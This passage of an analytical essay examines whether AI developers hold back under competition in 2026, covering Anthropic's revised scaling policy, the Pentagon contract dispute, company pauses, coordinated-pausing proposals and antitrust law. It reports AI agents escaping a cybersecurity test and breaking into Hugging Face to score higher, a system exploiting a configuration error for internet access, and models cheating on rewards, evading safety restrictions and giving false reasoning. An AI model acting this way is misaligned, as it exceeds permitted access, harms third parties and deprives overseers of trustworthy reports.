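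Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026. GovAI explains that Anthropic's old policy had committed it to pause if it couldn't provide the protection that a model required. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that unconditional pledge with regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, outside reviews of those reports, and a separate appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

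Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for dropping its safety promise. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that the company didn't think it made sense to make commitments on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead". Leading companies rarely admit so openly that rivals have made them promise less. Anthropic was not first on Epoch AI's index that month, so it was responding to pressure from just behind the leader, but the same reasoning would apply to a leader with a rival close behind.

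The loss may have been smaller than it looks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the new policy, argues that Anthropic had already changed some of its requirements when they became inconvenient. A promise gives limited protection if a company can rewrite it before having to keep it. Even so, having to rewrite a promise in public gives a company some reason to keep it. Anthropic gave up that protection along with the promise, because the new policy relies much more on the company's own judgment about whether a model's benefits exceed its risks.

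### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after Anthropic published the new policy, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

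The government could punish Anthropic for its refusal more easily because another supplier was available. A race to the bottom could work this way when the customer wants fewer restrictions, like a New York driver who wants a lenient garage.

However, it isn't clear how much lower OpenAI's standards were. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics thought the wording relied too heavily on existing law, and within days OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance. Altman conceded the company shouldn't have rushed. The rivalry therefore seems to have affected how quickly OpenAI signed, and perhaps how strong its protections were, but OpenAI did not openly abandon the limits Anthropic had insisted on.

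Some consumers rewarded Anthropic, and that weekend Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American App Store. Anthropic lost a government customer but gained consumers, so the case gives some support to the idea that customers can make it profitable for developers to be careful. But these consumers were responding to a dispute that had been in the news for days, and few safety decisions attract that much attention.

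### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to try to score higher. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August, and OpenAI did so again in September. These pauses are a test of whether companies will hold back when their rivals are close.

| Dates in 2026 | What the company held back | Competitors' launches around that time |
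|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
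| From 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Google gave some organisations Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

The September dates come from OpenAI's own account. Infobae's Spanish-language report *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026) summarises that account. A system inside the company had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

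OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can show restraint when a competitor is close behind or level with it. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, an ideal time to present a new model, was the next day. OpenAI expected the decision to become public and could have been tempted to release the model with a warning instead.

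OpenAI's restraint was also limited. It had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before it announced the decision, and it said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 in mid-October, its customers waited about a month longer for a better flagship model.

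The September pause lasted 11 days. At the recent pace of 14 points a year measured by Epoch AI, the frontier gains about 0.4 points in that time, well within the uncertainty of a single score. The real effect was probably smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models at one company, whose researchers could presumably do other work during it. A company would have to pause for longer, or repeatedly, to give safety research much more time.

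Most of these pauses followed incidents or the discovery of weak security, and OpenAI was facing pressure from politicians and the public. They did not begin as a plan to give safety work time to catch up. Pausing is also easier to justify to investors after an accident than before one, so these pauses don't show that OpenAI would delay development to improve safety without such a prompt.

### Whether customers moved

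OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout the pause, so its customers had no immediate reason to leave, and Astra was gaining business customers in September. A company whose current product is selling well risks less by holding back the next one, so OpenAI's pause is weak evidence about what would happen to a company that was losing customers.

Anthropic was closer to that position when it released Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. The release is consistent with the essay, which asked companies to slow down together but didn't ask them to stop releasing finished models. But it suggests Anthropic was unwilling to lose much of its competitive position by holding back alone.

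OpenAI's position was harder in the second week of November, when Fable 5.2 had just come out and OpenAI had gone six weeks without the model it had planned for October. Comparing business customers' spending in those weeks with their spending in the weeks before would be a better test of whether restraint reduces a company's sales than any evidence from September. Even that comparison would be difficult, because OpenAI responded to Fable 5.2 after eight days, and companies often take longer than that to change suppliers.

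### Slowing down together

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described how each company might prefer that they all slow down but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Altman, who has long supported faster development, said after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

That month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of development, but didn't yet ask for a slowdown. Infobae reported 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both companies endorsed the letter.

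Amodei was more direct in his September essay, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists his three steps. First, companies would bring in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to involve authoritarian ones. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree in advance on a capability level beyond which they would need stronger safety guarantees to continue, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which adds that no binding industry agreement exists.

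The White House accord of 29 September covers only the first of Amodei's steps. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to strengthen their internal controls and to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no common limit on the pace of development. It could still help companies that want to slow down together, because evaluators inside each company might notice if that company was secretly racing. The evaluators would need permission to report on the pace of development as well as its risks.

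### Antitrust law and the largest companies

An agreement between competitors to develop their products more slowly could break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from limiting competition among themselves. A safety motive isn't enough to make it legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that only Congress could make such an exception.

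Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow development, because such agreements may also hold back safety improvements. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the slowdown. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work when one of its models fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work, and everyone resumes once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

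- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- The developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- The developers all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

Agreements between developers raise the clearest antitrust problem. A law requiring them to pause would avoid it. Developers who decide separately face less antitrust risk, but each has to trust the others to pause. Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

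*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics also worry a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading developers just as many others are trying to catch up. The companies calling for a slower pace would benefit from this, so their proposals deserve some suspicion.

Whether a limit on AI development would let rivals catch up depends on the type of limit. Suppose the leader scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, a smaller company scores 150, and both gain 14 points a year. The smaller company is then almost nine months behind. If a rule halves everyone's pace, the gap stays at 10 points but grows to 17 months, so the leader's position becomes more secure. If a rule instead stops everyone at 165 until safety improves, the leader reaches that score after about four months and has to wait, and the smaller company catches up about nine months later.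 A ceiling on capability, like the one Pachocki proposed, could therefore help companies that are behind.

Complying with the rules would still burden small companies more. A $20 million audit takes 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply its proposed rules only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that start-ups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them. Large customers might, for example, demand the same safety documents from every supplier.

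### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models much more capable than the ones on sale.

The employees described two technical problems. First, models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them, sometimes by evading safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the newest models reveal less of that reasoning and sometimes give false explanations. Some employees thought these problems had solutions, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.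 Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reports that they thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

The employees' accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models. But people at both companies described similar problems, and some of their warnings could reduce the value of their own shares.

One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse and remove the pressure to launch before a competitor, but companies could still race by using their best models to build the next ones, and they would know less about each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy can make mutual restraint collapse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

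OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI had announced on 18 November that it would hold models back when it needed more time, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Delaying pretraining can slow development as well as the public launch.

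Investors now have a more direct say in how long Anthropic can delay releasing a model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* noted that the company's shares fell below their IPO price on the day Axios published its report. The fall came in premarket trading, so it may have been unrelated to the report. But a company with a falling share price will find it harder to justify delaying its next model to shareholders while a competitor's is already on sale.
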